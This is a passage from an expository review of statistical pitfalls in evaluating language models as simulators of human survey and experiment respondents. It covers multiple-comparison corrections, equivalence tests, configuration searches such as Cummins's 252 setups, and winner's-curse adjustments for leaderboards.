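If the smallest p-value passes the Bonferroni threshold, that is enough to show that some model matches people. The number of small p-values is also evidence. Ten independent tests of models unrelated to human judgment would produce six or more p-values below 0.05 only about three times in a million. The ten results above could therefore leave little doubt that some of the models are related to human judgment, even though Holm's method identifies only two. This argument is much weaker for models that resemble each other, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

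Holm is the right choice if a paper names particular models as good and readers will rely on each name. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a shortlist that the researcher will test again on new people, because a false entry then wastes only part of the next study. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for exploratory work because it misses fewer real effects.

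Claiming that model A beats model B requires a paired test, which compares the two models question by question and so removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. It also requires correcting for many more tests, because K models form K × (K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. That is 190 pairs for 20 models and 990 for 45. The results for different pairs can be correlated positively or negatively, since a lucky score for A makes A look better against B and C look worse against A. Holm's correction remains valid under this dependence, as does the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which can be used if the researcher only wants to limit the share of false differences among those reported.

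Mandujano Reyes shows the effect on a real ranking of six open models that answered the same 1,497 academic questions. Their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. One of those three was no longer significant under another defensible analysis, which gave a p-value of .0034 against a cutoff of .0033. The same methods apply when the score is distance from human answers instead of accuracy.

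It is more honest to report such results by giving tied models the same rank. Arawjo's software does this by sorting models into bands. One intended use is to compare eight models, each with five prompts, on 30 test items, which makes 40 configurations and 780 possible pairs. With so little data, a configuration would need a very large lead to rank first alone.

### Counting the tests

A correction works only if it accounts for every test that could have produced the claim. *evalci* (2026), which describes another software package, ranks nine models by accuracy on a set of questions. It discusses only the eight gaps between adjacent models but corrects for all 36 pairs, because which models were adjacent depended on the results. Even with 14,042 questions, gaps of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points were not significant after correction. Likewise, a researcher who tries 20 models and publishes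 results for three has to correct for all 20.

Researchers don't have to correct for every test in a paper at once. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. Its 16 main tests form one family, of which seven are significant without correction and six after Holm correction, while 24 robustness checks form another. Such grouping can mislead if researchers choose the groups after seeing the results. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a study of whether giving four models different personas changed their accuracy, only five of 720 comparisons were significant before correction, and two after correction within each group of personas. A single correction for all 720 would have been stricter, but the choice hardly affects the conclusion here, since 720 tests at the 5% level would produce about 36 false positives on average if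 no persona had any effect.

### What correction costs

Stricter cutoffs also reject models that really do match people. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If a model's true correlation with people is 0.4, an uncorrected test on 50 scenarios has about 90% power. A Bonferroni correction for 20 models reduces that to just over 50%.

More human data can restore the power lost to the stricter cutoff. About 95 scenarios bring it back to 90% for 20 tests, and about 120 are enough for 100 tests. Going from one model to 20 nearly doubles the number of scenarios required, but going from 20 to 100 adds only about a quarter.

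Arawjo warns that corrections such as Bonferroni can be too strict when all comparisons use the same items, because the tests are then strongly dependent. Bonferroni was only slightly too strict in Mandujano Reyes's simulation, where it produced a family-wise error rate of 4.2% instead of the permitted 5%. But the simulated models were only moderately correlated, and the gap grows as models become more alike.

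### When "no significant difference" counts as success

In some studies, the null hypothesis is that the model and people give the same answers, and the researchers treat a failure to reject it as a match. This makes weak studies more likely to produce a match, because a test with less data is less likely to detect a difference.

Suppose researchers test 20 models that all differ from people, and each independent test has 80% power to detect the difference. Each model then has a 20% chance of showing no significant difference. On average, four models will appear to match people, and at least one will in about 99% of such studies, even though none actually does.

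Correcting for multiple tests makes this worse. Testing each model at a threshold of 0.0025 instead of 0.05 reduces the power from 80% to about 41%, so about 12 of the 20 models pass instead of four. The corrections limit false claims of a difference, but the errors here are false claims of a match. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* states that "Non-significance after correction is not an equivalence result."

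### Is a skateboard a vehicle?

A simulation of a well-known legal survey shows that such a test can establish little. Legal philosophers have argued since 1958 about what a rule banning vehicles from a park would cover. In 2020 the legal scholar Kevin Tobia published a survey that asked 2,835 people whether 25 objects, including cars, skateboards and crutches, were vehicles.

Kruse (2025), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, simulated the survey with GPT-4o. Kruse gave each of 2,835 artificial respondents ten traits, such as age, education and vehicle ownership, then grouped similar respondents into batches of 25. For each batch and object, the model chose one of seven phrases, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all", to describe the share of the batch that would answer yes. Kruse compared the simulated yes-rates with the human ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, obtained p = 0.915, and concluded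 that language models could be "functionally equivalent" to human surveys for testing ordinary meaning.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two lists of numbers. It calculates the share of each list that falls below each possible cutoff, and its result depends on the largest gap between the two shares at any cutoff. Two lists of 25 yes-rates with a largest gap of 4 in 25 give a p-value of 0.915, which indicates that the sample size in this test was 25 objects, not 2,835 people. The gap would have to be at least 10 in 25 to reach significance at the 5% level, so a simulation could be wrong by a wide margin and still pass.

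The test result also doesn't depend on which yes-rate belongs to which object. If GPT-4o had swapped its predictions for the car and the crutches, the p-value would still be 0.915. Kruse's chart of the yes-rates is much better evidence, because it compares people and the model object by object and shows close agreement on nearly all of them. The average gap per object, with a confidence interval, would have measured that agreement more directly than the test did.

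Even good agreement on these 25 objects would be less impressive than it looks, because Kruse's method followed earlier attempts on the same survey. In *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning*, Engel and McAdams (2024) tried four prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first asked the original question, the second had the model define "vehicle" before answering, and the third asked it to estimate the percentage of respondents who said yes. None of these came close to the human data. The fourth prompt, which replaced percentages with the seven phrases, did much better, and Kruse adopted its scale. Kruse's method, the fifth, therefore uses a scale that was chosen partly because it fit the same human answers better.

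Kruse locks the prompt and settings in a public tool so that litigants can't try several and present the one that suits them. This is a sensible precaution, but checking whether the locked version works would require testing it on other words, with human answers that were not used to design it.

### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test requires evidence that a model matches people. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, for example 5 percentage points. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, and the model passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. At the 5% level, this requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −5 and 5 percentage points.

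| Estimated difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 points | −4.6 to 8.6 | No significant difference | Fails |
| 2 points | 1 point | 0.4 to 3.6 | Significant difference | Passes |

Both rows describe a model that overestimates support by 2 points. The model does better on the ordinary test in the small, noisy study and better on the equivalence test in the precise study, where the difference is real but too small to matter.

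A model that differs from people by 5 points or more now has at most a 5% chance of passing. Among 20 such models, at most one will pass on average, and the corrections for multiple tests work as intended again. But the result is only as meaningful as the margin, and a researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can make almost any model pass.

### Why matching significance is a weak criterion

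Another common approach is to run a published experiment on a model and check whether the same effects are significant in the same direction. Hullman and colleagues call this a coarse form of validation. The largest example began as *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The published version, in *Nature Computational Science*, covers 156 experiments from psychology and management and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

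Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* reports that the three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. But where the human experiment had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that they reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

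These numbers make the success rate much less informative. A procedure that declared every effect significant would reproduce all the real ones if it got their direction right. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of main effects and produced significant results for 71.6% of the effects that were null in people. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because only the first requires the right direction, but they are so close that a significant result from GPT-4 is only weak evidence that the human study found one.

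Some of the extra effects may be real. Many human studies are too small to detect modest effects, as Hullman and colleagues point out, so a null result in people doesn't prove there is no effect. But models also have an artificial advantage in reaching significance, which depends on the size of a difference relative to the noise in the answers. Li Ning, who led the research, suggests that people's answers are noisy while repeated runs of one model are much alike. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ by 0.2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. If a model reproduces the difference exactly but its answers have half the standard deviation, the p-value falls to about 0.005. A researcher can also generate more simulated participants at almost no cost, until even a trivial difference becomes significant.

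Comparing effect sizes is a harder test. In the 2024 version of Cui and colleagues' paper, only 19.4% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size. Some misses are expected because the original estimates are noisy too. But when a human study is repeated exactly with the same number of people, the new 95% interval contains the original estimate about 83% of the time.

Counting how many significant results a model reproduces is also too coarse a way to rank models. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments and counted an experiment as replicated only if the model's responses supported both of the experiment's hypotheses at the 1% level. Nearly all the models failed to replicate at least one experiment. If a model has an 80% chance of replicating any given experiment, its count out of nine will vary by about 1.2 by chance,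 so a lead of one or two experiments doesn't establish that one model is better.

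## What a search over hundreds of configurations found

The model is only one of the choices in a configuration, and a few options for each choice produce hundreds of combinations. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at the universities of Bern and Oxford, compared 252 configurations with the same human data. The study measures more directly than any other so far how much these choices matter and whether the best configuration still performs well on new people.

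### An old problem in psychology

Psychologists know this problem from analyzing their own data. A researcher can keep outliers or drop them, control for age or not, and report one outcome or combine two. In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed that undisclosed choices like these push the false-positive rate far above 5%, which "allows presenting anything as significant". Gelman and Loken later called the choices a garden of forking paths. They argued that even a researcher who runs a single analysis can have this problem if different data would have led to a different analysis.

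One remedy is a specification curve. The researcher lists every defensible version of the analysis, runs them all and plots the results from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each result marked underneath. If nearly all versions agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choices.

Cummins applies this to silicon samples, where researchers' choices affect the data as well as the analysis. A researcher who has a human benchmark and reports only the best configuration will overstate its fidelity. A silicon sample would be most useful when there is no benchmark, but then nothing stops the researcher from keeping whichever configuration supports the hypothesis.

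### 252 simulations of the same 85 people

The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. The Belief in a Just World scale has six statements about whether people get what they deserve. On the Gut Feelings scale, people rate how positive they feel toward African Americans and toward European Americans, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

Cummins used nine models. Seven were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, and the other two were Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Four models ran at low and high reasoning effort and five ran at four temperatures, for 28 model settings in total. Cummins ran each setting with three amounts of information about the respondent (none, age and gender, or a fuller profile that included income and politics) and three ways of asking (all eight questions at once,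 one scale per call, or one question per call).

Cummins scored each configuration on how well it ranked the 85 people, how closely it matched the distribution of human scores, and whether it reproduced the correlation between the two scales. Cummins compared the distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the simulated scores would have to move on average to match the human ones, expressed as a fraction of the scale.

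| Measure | Human reference | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking people, Just World (correlation) | | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking people, Gut Feelings (correlation) | | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance, Just World | 0.05 between random halves | average 0.19, middle 95% from 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Distance, Gut Feelings | 0.03 between random halves | average 0.07, middle 95% from 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Correlation between the scales | 0.26 | average 0.21, from −0.40 to 0.78 |

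No configuration ranked people well. On Gut Feelings, the range of results is no wider than chance would produce, since 233 independent configurations with no relation to the human scores would typically give values from about −0.3 to 0.3. The best result on Just World, 0.40, is harder to attribute to chance, because a result that high would occur by chance in only about 3% of such searches.

The average distance on Just World is nearly 6 points on a scale from 6 to 36, about four times the distance between two random halves of the human sample. But a few configurations matched the distribution as well as real people would have.

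Cummins's conclusion that the results show no apparent order is too strong. In his regressions, the amount of demographic information explains about 37% of the variation in how well configurations ranked people on Just World, and more information generally helped. It explains only about 8% of the variation in errors on the between-scale correlation, which is the noisiest of the three measures and the one on which the results look most erratic.

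GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1, with full profiles and one question per call, produced a correlation of 0.24, the closest of any configuration to the human correlation. With everything else unchanged, temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 gave 0.17, 0.00 and −0.18. Cummins presents this as evidence that minor changes have dramatic effects, but part of the variation is probably chance, because a correlation from 85 simulated people has a standard error of about 0.11 and Cummins ran each configuration only once.

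### Success on one measure rarely carried over

Configurations that did well on one measure often did no better than the rest on another. Those that ranked people better on Just World also tended to match its distribution better (a correlation of 0.39) and to rank people slightly better on Gut Feelings (0.25). But how well a configuration matched one scale's distribution had no clear relation to how well it matched the other's (0.12).

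Configurations that ranked people better on Just World made larger errors on the correlation between the scales (0.24). The paper's text reports this relationship as significant for both scales, but its table shows significance only for Just World.

The reversal may occur because a model with a full profile infers both attitudes from the same few cues, such as the person's politics. This would improve the ranking but also make the two scales too strongly correlated. Whatever the cause, a researcher who chose a configuration for its ranking of people would have had no reason to trust its correlations.

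### How much of the spread is noise

The human correlation of 0.26 is very uncertain because it comes from only 85 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. To measure the effect of this uncertainty, Cummins split the people into random halves 1,000 times and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the configurations, so a typical configuration predicted half the sample about as well as the other half did. This is only weak evidence that the models are accurate, because 42 people give a very poor estimate of a correlation.

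In 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration beat the human half, although on average only 45.4% of configurations did. The size of the search almost guarantees the first figure. The human half typically misses the target by 0.24, so any configuration that comes closer than that beats it. More than 200 configurations are spread between −0.40 and 0.78, so at least one is nearly always close enough. A researcher who reported only the best configuration could claim in almost every split that a language model had outperformed real people.

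The most successful configuration beat the human half in 89% of its splits. It used GPT-5 nano at high reasoning effort, with one scale per call and no information about the respondents. The seven best configurations all had little or no demographic information. Cummins points out that this contradicts the premise that each simulated person in a silicon sample stands for a particular kind of human.

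The winning configuration's correlation was probably pure chance. Its 85 simulated people all had identical prompts, and their two scores came from separate calls. Unless those calls shared earlier answers, which the paper doesn't describe, nothing connected the two scores, so their true correlation was zero. The same is true of all 56 configurations that gave no demographics and used separate calls, although some dropped out because their answers never varied. If 50 such configurations each simulate 85 people, the highest correlation will typically be about 0.25, almost exactly the human value.

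The comparison with human halves also favors any configuration with a correlation near 0.26. The correlation among all 85 people, 0.26, usually lies between the correlations in the two halves, so a fixed guess of 0.26 would be closer to each half than the halves are to each other in nearly every split.

Noise in the simulated samples also accounts for part of the spread. If every configuration had the same true correlation of 0.21, sampling error would still spread the estimates for 232 of them from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The observed range is about twice as wide, so sampling error doesn't explain all of it.

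Cummins addressed run-to-run randomness by looking only at the 31 usable configurations with temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt. Their correlations still ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so randomness in sampling answers can't be the main cause of the spread. At temperature 0, however, simulated people with similar profiles give identical answers, so a few unusual ones can determine the correlation. Both extremes of the study come from this subset, which makes them poor evidence of how much ordinary configurations differ.

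### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

To guard against picking a configuration that did well by chance, a researcher can choose it using data from some of the people and test it on the rest. Cummins tried this with one random split. In the first half, the configuration whose correlation was closest to the human one was o4-mini at low reasoning effort, asked one scale per call.

| Half of the sample | Correlation among people | Correlation in the chosen configuration | Error |
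|---|---|---|---|
| Used to choose | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.003 |
| Held back | 0.357 | −0.02 | 0.381 |

The error was almost certain to grow, because the best of more than 200 configurations will match the target almost exactly by selection alone. The error on the held-back half, 0.381, is more informative because it is larger than the median error of 0.26 for all configurations. In this split, the search did worse than picking a configuration at random typically would.

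The correlation among people rose by 0.19 from one half to the other and the simulated correlation fell by 0.19, so the two changes contributed equally to the failure. Even a configuration whose simulated correlation had stayed at 0.169 would have missed the human correlation by 0.19. This single split shows that selection can fail badly on a sample this small, but not how often it does.

### The original GPT-3 study, repeated 66 ways

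Cummins's second study tests a result that helped start the field. Argyle and colleagues took respondents from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, hid one answer at a time, and had GPT-3 fill it in from the person's other answers. They then measured how strongly each pair of items was associated in the human data and in the simulated data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

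Cummins repeated this for 500 of the respondents, with eleven items that included age, church attendance, party and vote. The 66 configurations combined four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3) with different temperatures or reasoning efforts. They also differed in the format of the prompt (an interview, a narrative or bullet points) and in the amount of information about the person. Thirteen configurations produced too little usable output for the full analysis, partly because models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race.

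Among the other 53, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. GPT-3's original answers scored 0.72. Depending on the configuration, a researcher could have concluded that the method works well or barely works. The original interview prompt had no special advantage, as only two of the ten best configurations used it.

GPT-3 still matched the size of the human associations more closely than any of the 53 new configurations did. It differed from the human values by 0.05 on average, while the new configurations differed by 0.08 to 0.19. GPT-3 was a base model and the four newer models are aligned, so this may be another case of aligned models exaggerating how strongly people's answers are associated.

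The top score of 0.84 must come from fewer than 100 of the 500 respondents, because the best configuration with complete answers for at least 100 reached only 0.78. The top-scoring configuration was GPT-3.5 Turbo with a narrative prompt, full information and a temperature of 1.5, a setting at which models often produce unusable text.

Even so, the chosen configuration still performed well on respondents who weren't used to select it. Cummins again split the respondents into halves, and the same configuration had the highest correlation on the first half, at 0.877. Its correlation on the second half was slightly lower, at 0.804.

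Cummins attributes the different outcomes mainly to sample size, since each half of the sample had 250 people in the second study and about 42 in the first. The type of score probably matters too. In the first study, a configuration had to match one number, and when hundreds of configurations scatter around a number, some will match it by chance. In the second, a configuration had to reproduce the pattern across 55 pairs of items, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The model also had useful information, because a person's party and ideology strongly predict their vote, and these associations are large enough to appear in any half of the sample.

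A configuration that did well on new people from the same survey did poorly on a different task. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information at temperature 1.5 was the best choice for the election survey, but in the first study the same settings did worse than about three quarters of configurations on the correlation between scales. The two studies used different prompts, so this comparison is rough. Still, it shows why a published success is a weak reason to copy a configuration.

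### Repeated runs and newer models

The models Cummins tested are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Cummins saw no advantage for newer models, but the newest were small versions of GPT-5. The design also makes it hard to tell how much of the spread in results comes from the models themselves. Several later studies measure the sources of variation separately, usually with more data, though nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Cummins.

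Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, used five models to repeat six political science experiments. In these experiments, people choose between two profiles, such as two immigrants or two candidates, whose features vary at random. The researcher then estimates how much each feature affects the choice. For every estimate, Hung and colleagues divided the variation between settings by the typical sampling error. A ratio above 1 means the settings differ by more than sampling error.

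Changing the model often gave ratios above 1, sometimes far above. Changing only the temperature generally had a much smaller effect, and in one experiment the median ratio was close to zero. No model was consistently best across experiments and measures. These results, which separate out the noise, support Cummins's main conclusion. However, each experiment has thousands of choices, so a ratio above 1 can reflect a fairly small difference.

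The small effect of temperature also makes it more likely that the large swings Cummins saw when changing GPT-3.5's temperature were mostly noise.

The best choice among newer models also depends on the measure. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models answer a European survey on attitudes to AI in place of real respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individual people's answers, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers better.

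The winner of a large comparison may still be no better than a simpler method. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had completed several workplace questionnaires. Their score for each model combines six properties of the answers, including distributions, correlations and differences between groups.

The best model scored 0.81, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89. A statistical simulator without a language model, which the researchers had fitted to other employees, scored 0.82. But it needs real answers to the same questionnaires, so it can't replace a language model on new questions.

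Prompt wording can matter more than random variation between runs. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten questions about values, with different random seeds and 30 versions of the instructions. For 42% of model-question combinations, the variation within one model exceeded the variation between models. The random seeds contributed fairly little, but the design understates their effect for commercial models. One wording can likewise put a model well above or below its usual position in a ranking, although this study did not score models against people's answers to the same prompts.

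Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, compared two ways for simulated people to answer survey questions that allow several answers, a choice that Cummins didn't vary. They either listed the options that applied or gave a probability for each one. When they listed options, two of five models produced no simulated American who had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. Asking for probabilities reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons on two American questions with no limit on the number of answers. On a German question that allowed at most two answers, asking for probabilities made two of three models worse until Doudkin rescaled their probabilities.

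Doudkin, who works for Minds AI Labs, also asked models to estimate the population's percentages without describing any respondents. These estimates were more accurate than those of the panels that listed options in all nine comparisons, with an average error of 6.3 points instead of 12.4. Like the success of Cummins's configurations without demographics, this result shows that matching an overall figure is no evidence that a model has simulated individual people.

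Some choices, such as how questions are grouped into prompts, make little difference. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 simulate 2,012 Singaporeans 30 times each. Putting all the questions in one prompt matched people at least as well as using many separate calls, at half the cost. Cummins had also found little effect of grouping, except on the distribution of Gut Feelings.

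Broad conclusions can hold across most configurations even when the exact numbers vary. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh ran 600 configurations of six models on three questions from the 2024 American election survey. Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of configurations on two questions and 83% on the third. But on the questions the researchers considered well posed, the simulated gap was about twice the human one. The most influential choice depended on the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variation and the model 6.5%, while on the other two questions the model mattered most.

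## How far the best score is inflated when models resemble each other

When a researcher tests many models on one human benchmark, the best score usually exceeds the true performance of the model that achieved it. This inflation, called the winner's curse, is smaller when the benchmark is large or the models resemble each other. In human simulation, the choice of people who supplied the answers also contributes to it.

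### Why the best of many fair scores is too high

Each model's score is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many random samples of questions. But the highest of several scores is biased upward, because a model is more likely to come first when its error raises its score.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulate two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the winner scores 51.5% on average, although its true rate averages 50.3%. The worse model wins 43% of the time. When the true rates are ten points apart, the better model nearly always wins and the inflation almost disappears.

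If the models are equally good and their errors are independent, the inflation depends only on the number of models and the standard error of a score. It is 0.56 standard errors for two models, 1.87 for 20 and about 2.2 for 45. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the inflation takes four times as many questions. Adding models matters much less, since going from 20 models to 45 raises the inflation by less than a fifth.

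Suppose a model's distance from the human shares varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. On 30 questions, the best of 20 equally good, independent models will appear about 0.05 closer to the human shares than it really is. On the 7,167 questions in SimBench's first split, the best of 45 such models would appear only about 0.004 too close, or roughly one point of SimBench score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led by six points, so luck with the questions can't explain its first place. This conclusion applies to new questions from the same 20 datasets. For a new kind of study, the sample size is closer to the number of datasets than to the number of questions, and luck could matter much more.

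### Estimating the inflation by resampling

Nobody knows the models' true performance, so Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by repeatedly ranking the models on random selections of the same tasks. Their method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, starts from a table with one row for each of the N tasks and one column for each model.

1. Draw m rows at random with replacement, where m is N to the power 0.9, rounded down (268 rows for 500 tasks). Each row keeps all the models' results on that task, which preserves the similarity between models.
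2. Rank the models on the drawn rows and find the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn rows and subtract the same model's score on all N tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m ÷ N), because scores from fewer tasks contain more noise.

adjustment = √(m ÷ N) × average of (winner's score on the drawn rows − its score on all N tasks)

The researcher subtracts the adjustment from the top score on the real leaderboard. The same steps give an adjustment for second place, third place and so on.

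The resamples have to be smaller than the original dataset because the observed gaps between models are partly noise. With full-size resamples, a model that was lucky in the original data keeps winning, so the estimated inflation is too small. Smaller resamples contain more noise, so nearly equal models trade places more often. Xu and colleagues checked this in simulations modeled on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The winner's raw score was on average 1.41 percentage points too high. Correcting it with full-size resamples reduced the excess to 0.46 points, and using smaller resamples reduced it to 0.21.

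They then applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjustment | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
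| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

An adjustment of 0.90 is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

The last column comes from the same resamples. A model's rank interval is the range of places it occupies in the middle 80% of them. Xu and colleagues build each tier by going down the leaderboard and adding models as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one place. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders each have a rank interval of first to sixth, and the model in third place wins 26% of the resamples, nearly as many as either leader. Widening the intervals from 80% to 99% of resamples increases the leading tier from 13 models to 29.

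To test the adjustment on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score fell by 2.38 points. After adjustment, the average error was 0.73 points, but the adjusted score was still 3.2 points too high on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks and 1.6 points too low on Tau2 Airline. The adjustment also leaves most of the ordinary noise in place. In the simulations, it reduced the typical error of the winner's score only from 1.97 to 1.55 points.

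All 14 benchmarks measure capability, such as fixing software, and none measures how well a model predicts people. The method applies directly when a simulation score is an average over questions, as total variation distance usually is. Small benchmarks are the more relevant comparison because many human studies have fewer than 100 items, such as the 30 moral scenarios Schröder and colleagues used. A correlation across scenarios isn't an average, so the proofs don't cover it, although a researcher can still resample the scenarios and rank the models again. The method also treats the human answers as fixed, so it leaves out part of the noise.

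### Models that make the same mistakes

The winner's curse comes only from luck that differs between models. An easy set of questions raises every score and can't change who wins. If the scores of equally good models have a correlation of ρ across random sets of questions, then

inflation = √(1 − ρ) × inflation for independent models

The table applies this to 20 equally good models.

| Correlation between scores | Inflation, in standard errors | Independent models with about the same inflation |
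|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 6 or 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | fewer than 2 |

Testing 20 near-copies of one model is therefore much safer than testing 20 unrelated ones, as far as the top score is concerned.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, where random wrong answers would agree 13% of the time, and 60% of the time on the smaller one, where the chance rate is 33%. The study also had 20 models rate how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched.

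Models from the same developer agreed more, as did models with the same base architecture or similar size. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and a shared architecture added 7.6. But models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

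More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after adjusting for developer and, where the data allowed it, for architecture and size. The models most likely to top a ranking are therefore also the most alike in their errors. On the smaller leaderboard, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because those that strong models still miss may have an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key.

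This similarity makes agreement between models weaker evidence. If 20 models all predict that a policy will be popular, a reader may be inclined to count 20 votes. When K models make errors of equal size with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent models. The résumé task is the closest of the three to human simulation, because Kim and colleagues measured errors as the difference between a model's rating and a human one. For average models from different developers, those errors correlated at 0.65. At that value, 20 models are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

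The figure of 0.65 is probably too high, because subtracting the same human rating from two models' ratings makes the differences correlate even if the models have nothing in common. If the human rating were as noisy as each model's, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has the same problem. It reports an average error correlation of 0.77 when GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events, and concludes that the three act as "a single oracle with noise". But each error is a forecast minus an outcome of 0 or 1, and the outcome is the same for all three. If half the events happened and two forecasters guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would correlate at 0.86. The leaderboard results are better evidence of similarity, because they compare the wrong answers themselves.

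### Attempts that nobody reports

Correcting the top score requires the results of every model tested, but readers often see only the best result. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and released the best. Readers also can't correct the score when a researcher tries 27 prompts on a human benchmark and describes only one.

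Yang and Chen don't try to guess the number of hidden attempts. They calculate how many a published lead could survive. In their model, the score of variant v has four parts:

score = μ + √ρ_b × Z + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) × F + √(1 − ρ_w) × ε

Here μ is the variant's true performance and Z is luck that all models share, such as easy questions. F is luck that only the variants of one family share, and ε is the variant's own luck. Two variants have correlation ρ_w, and a variant and the rival model have correlation ρ_b.

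Z cancels when one subtracts the rival's score. F and the rival's own luck move all the variants' leads up or down together by the same amount, G. Once G is known, only the independent parts remain. If k variants are all exactly as good as the rival, the probability that at least one of them leads by more than m is

1 − Φ((m − G) ÷ √(1 − ρ_w))^k

averaged over the possible values of G, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the lead that the best of 27 variants needs for significance at the 5% level when ρ_b is 0.5.

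| Correlation between the variants | Lead required, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| Unknown (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

A single attempt would need a lead of only 1.64, so ignoring the search is a much bigger mistake than getting the correlation somewhat wrong.

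To be safe, the calculation has to use the lowest correlation between any two variants rather than the average. A family of many near-copies and one unusual variant has a high average correlation, but the unusual variant still gives the developer another real chance at a lucky score.

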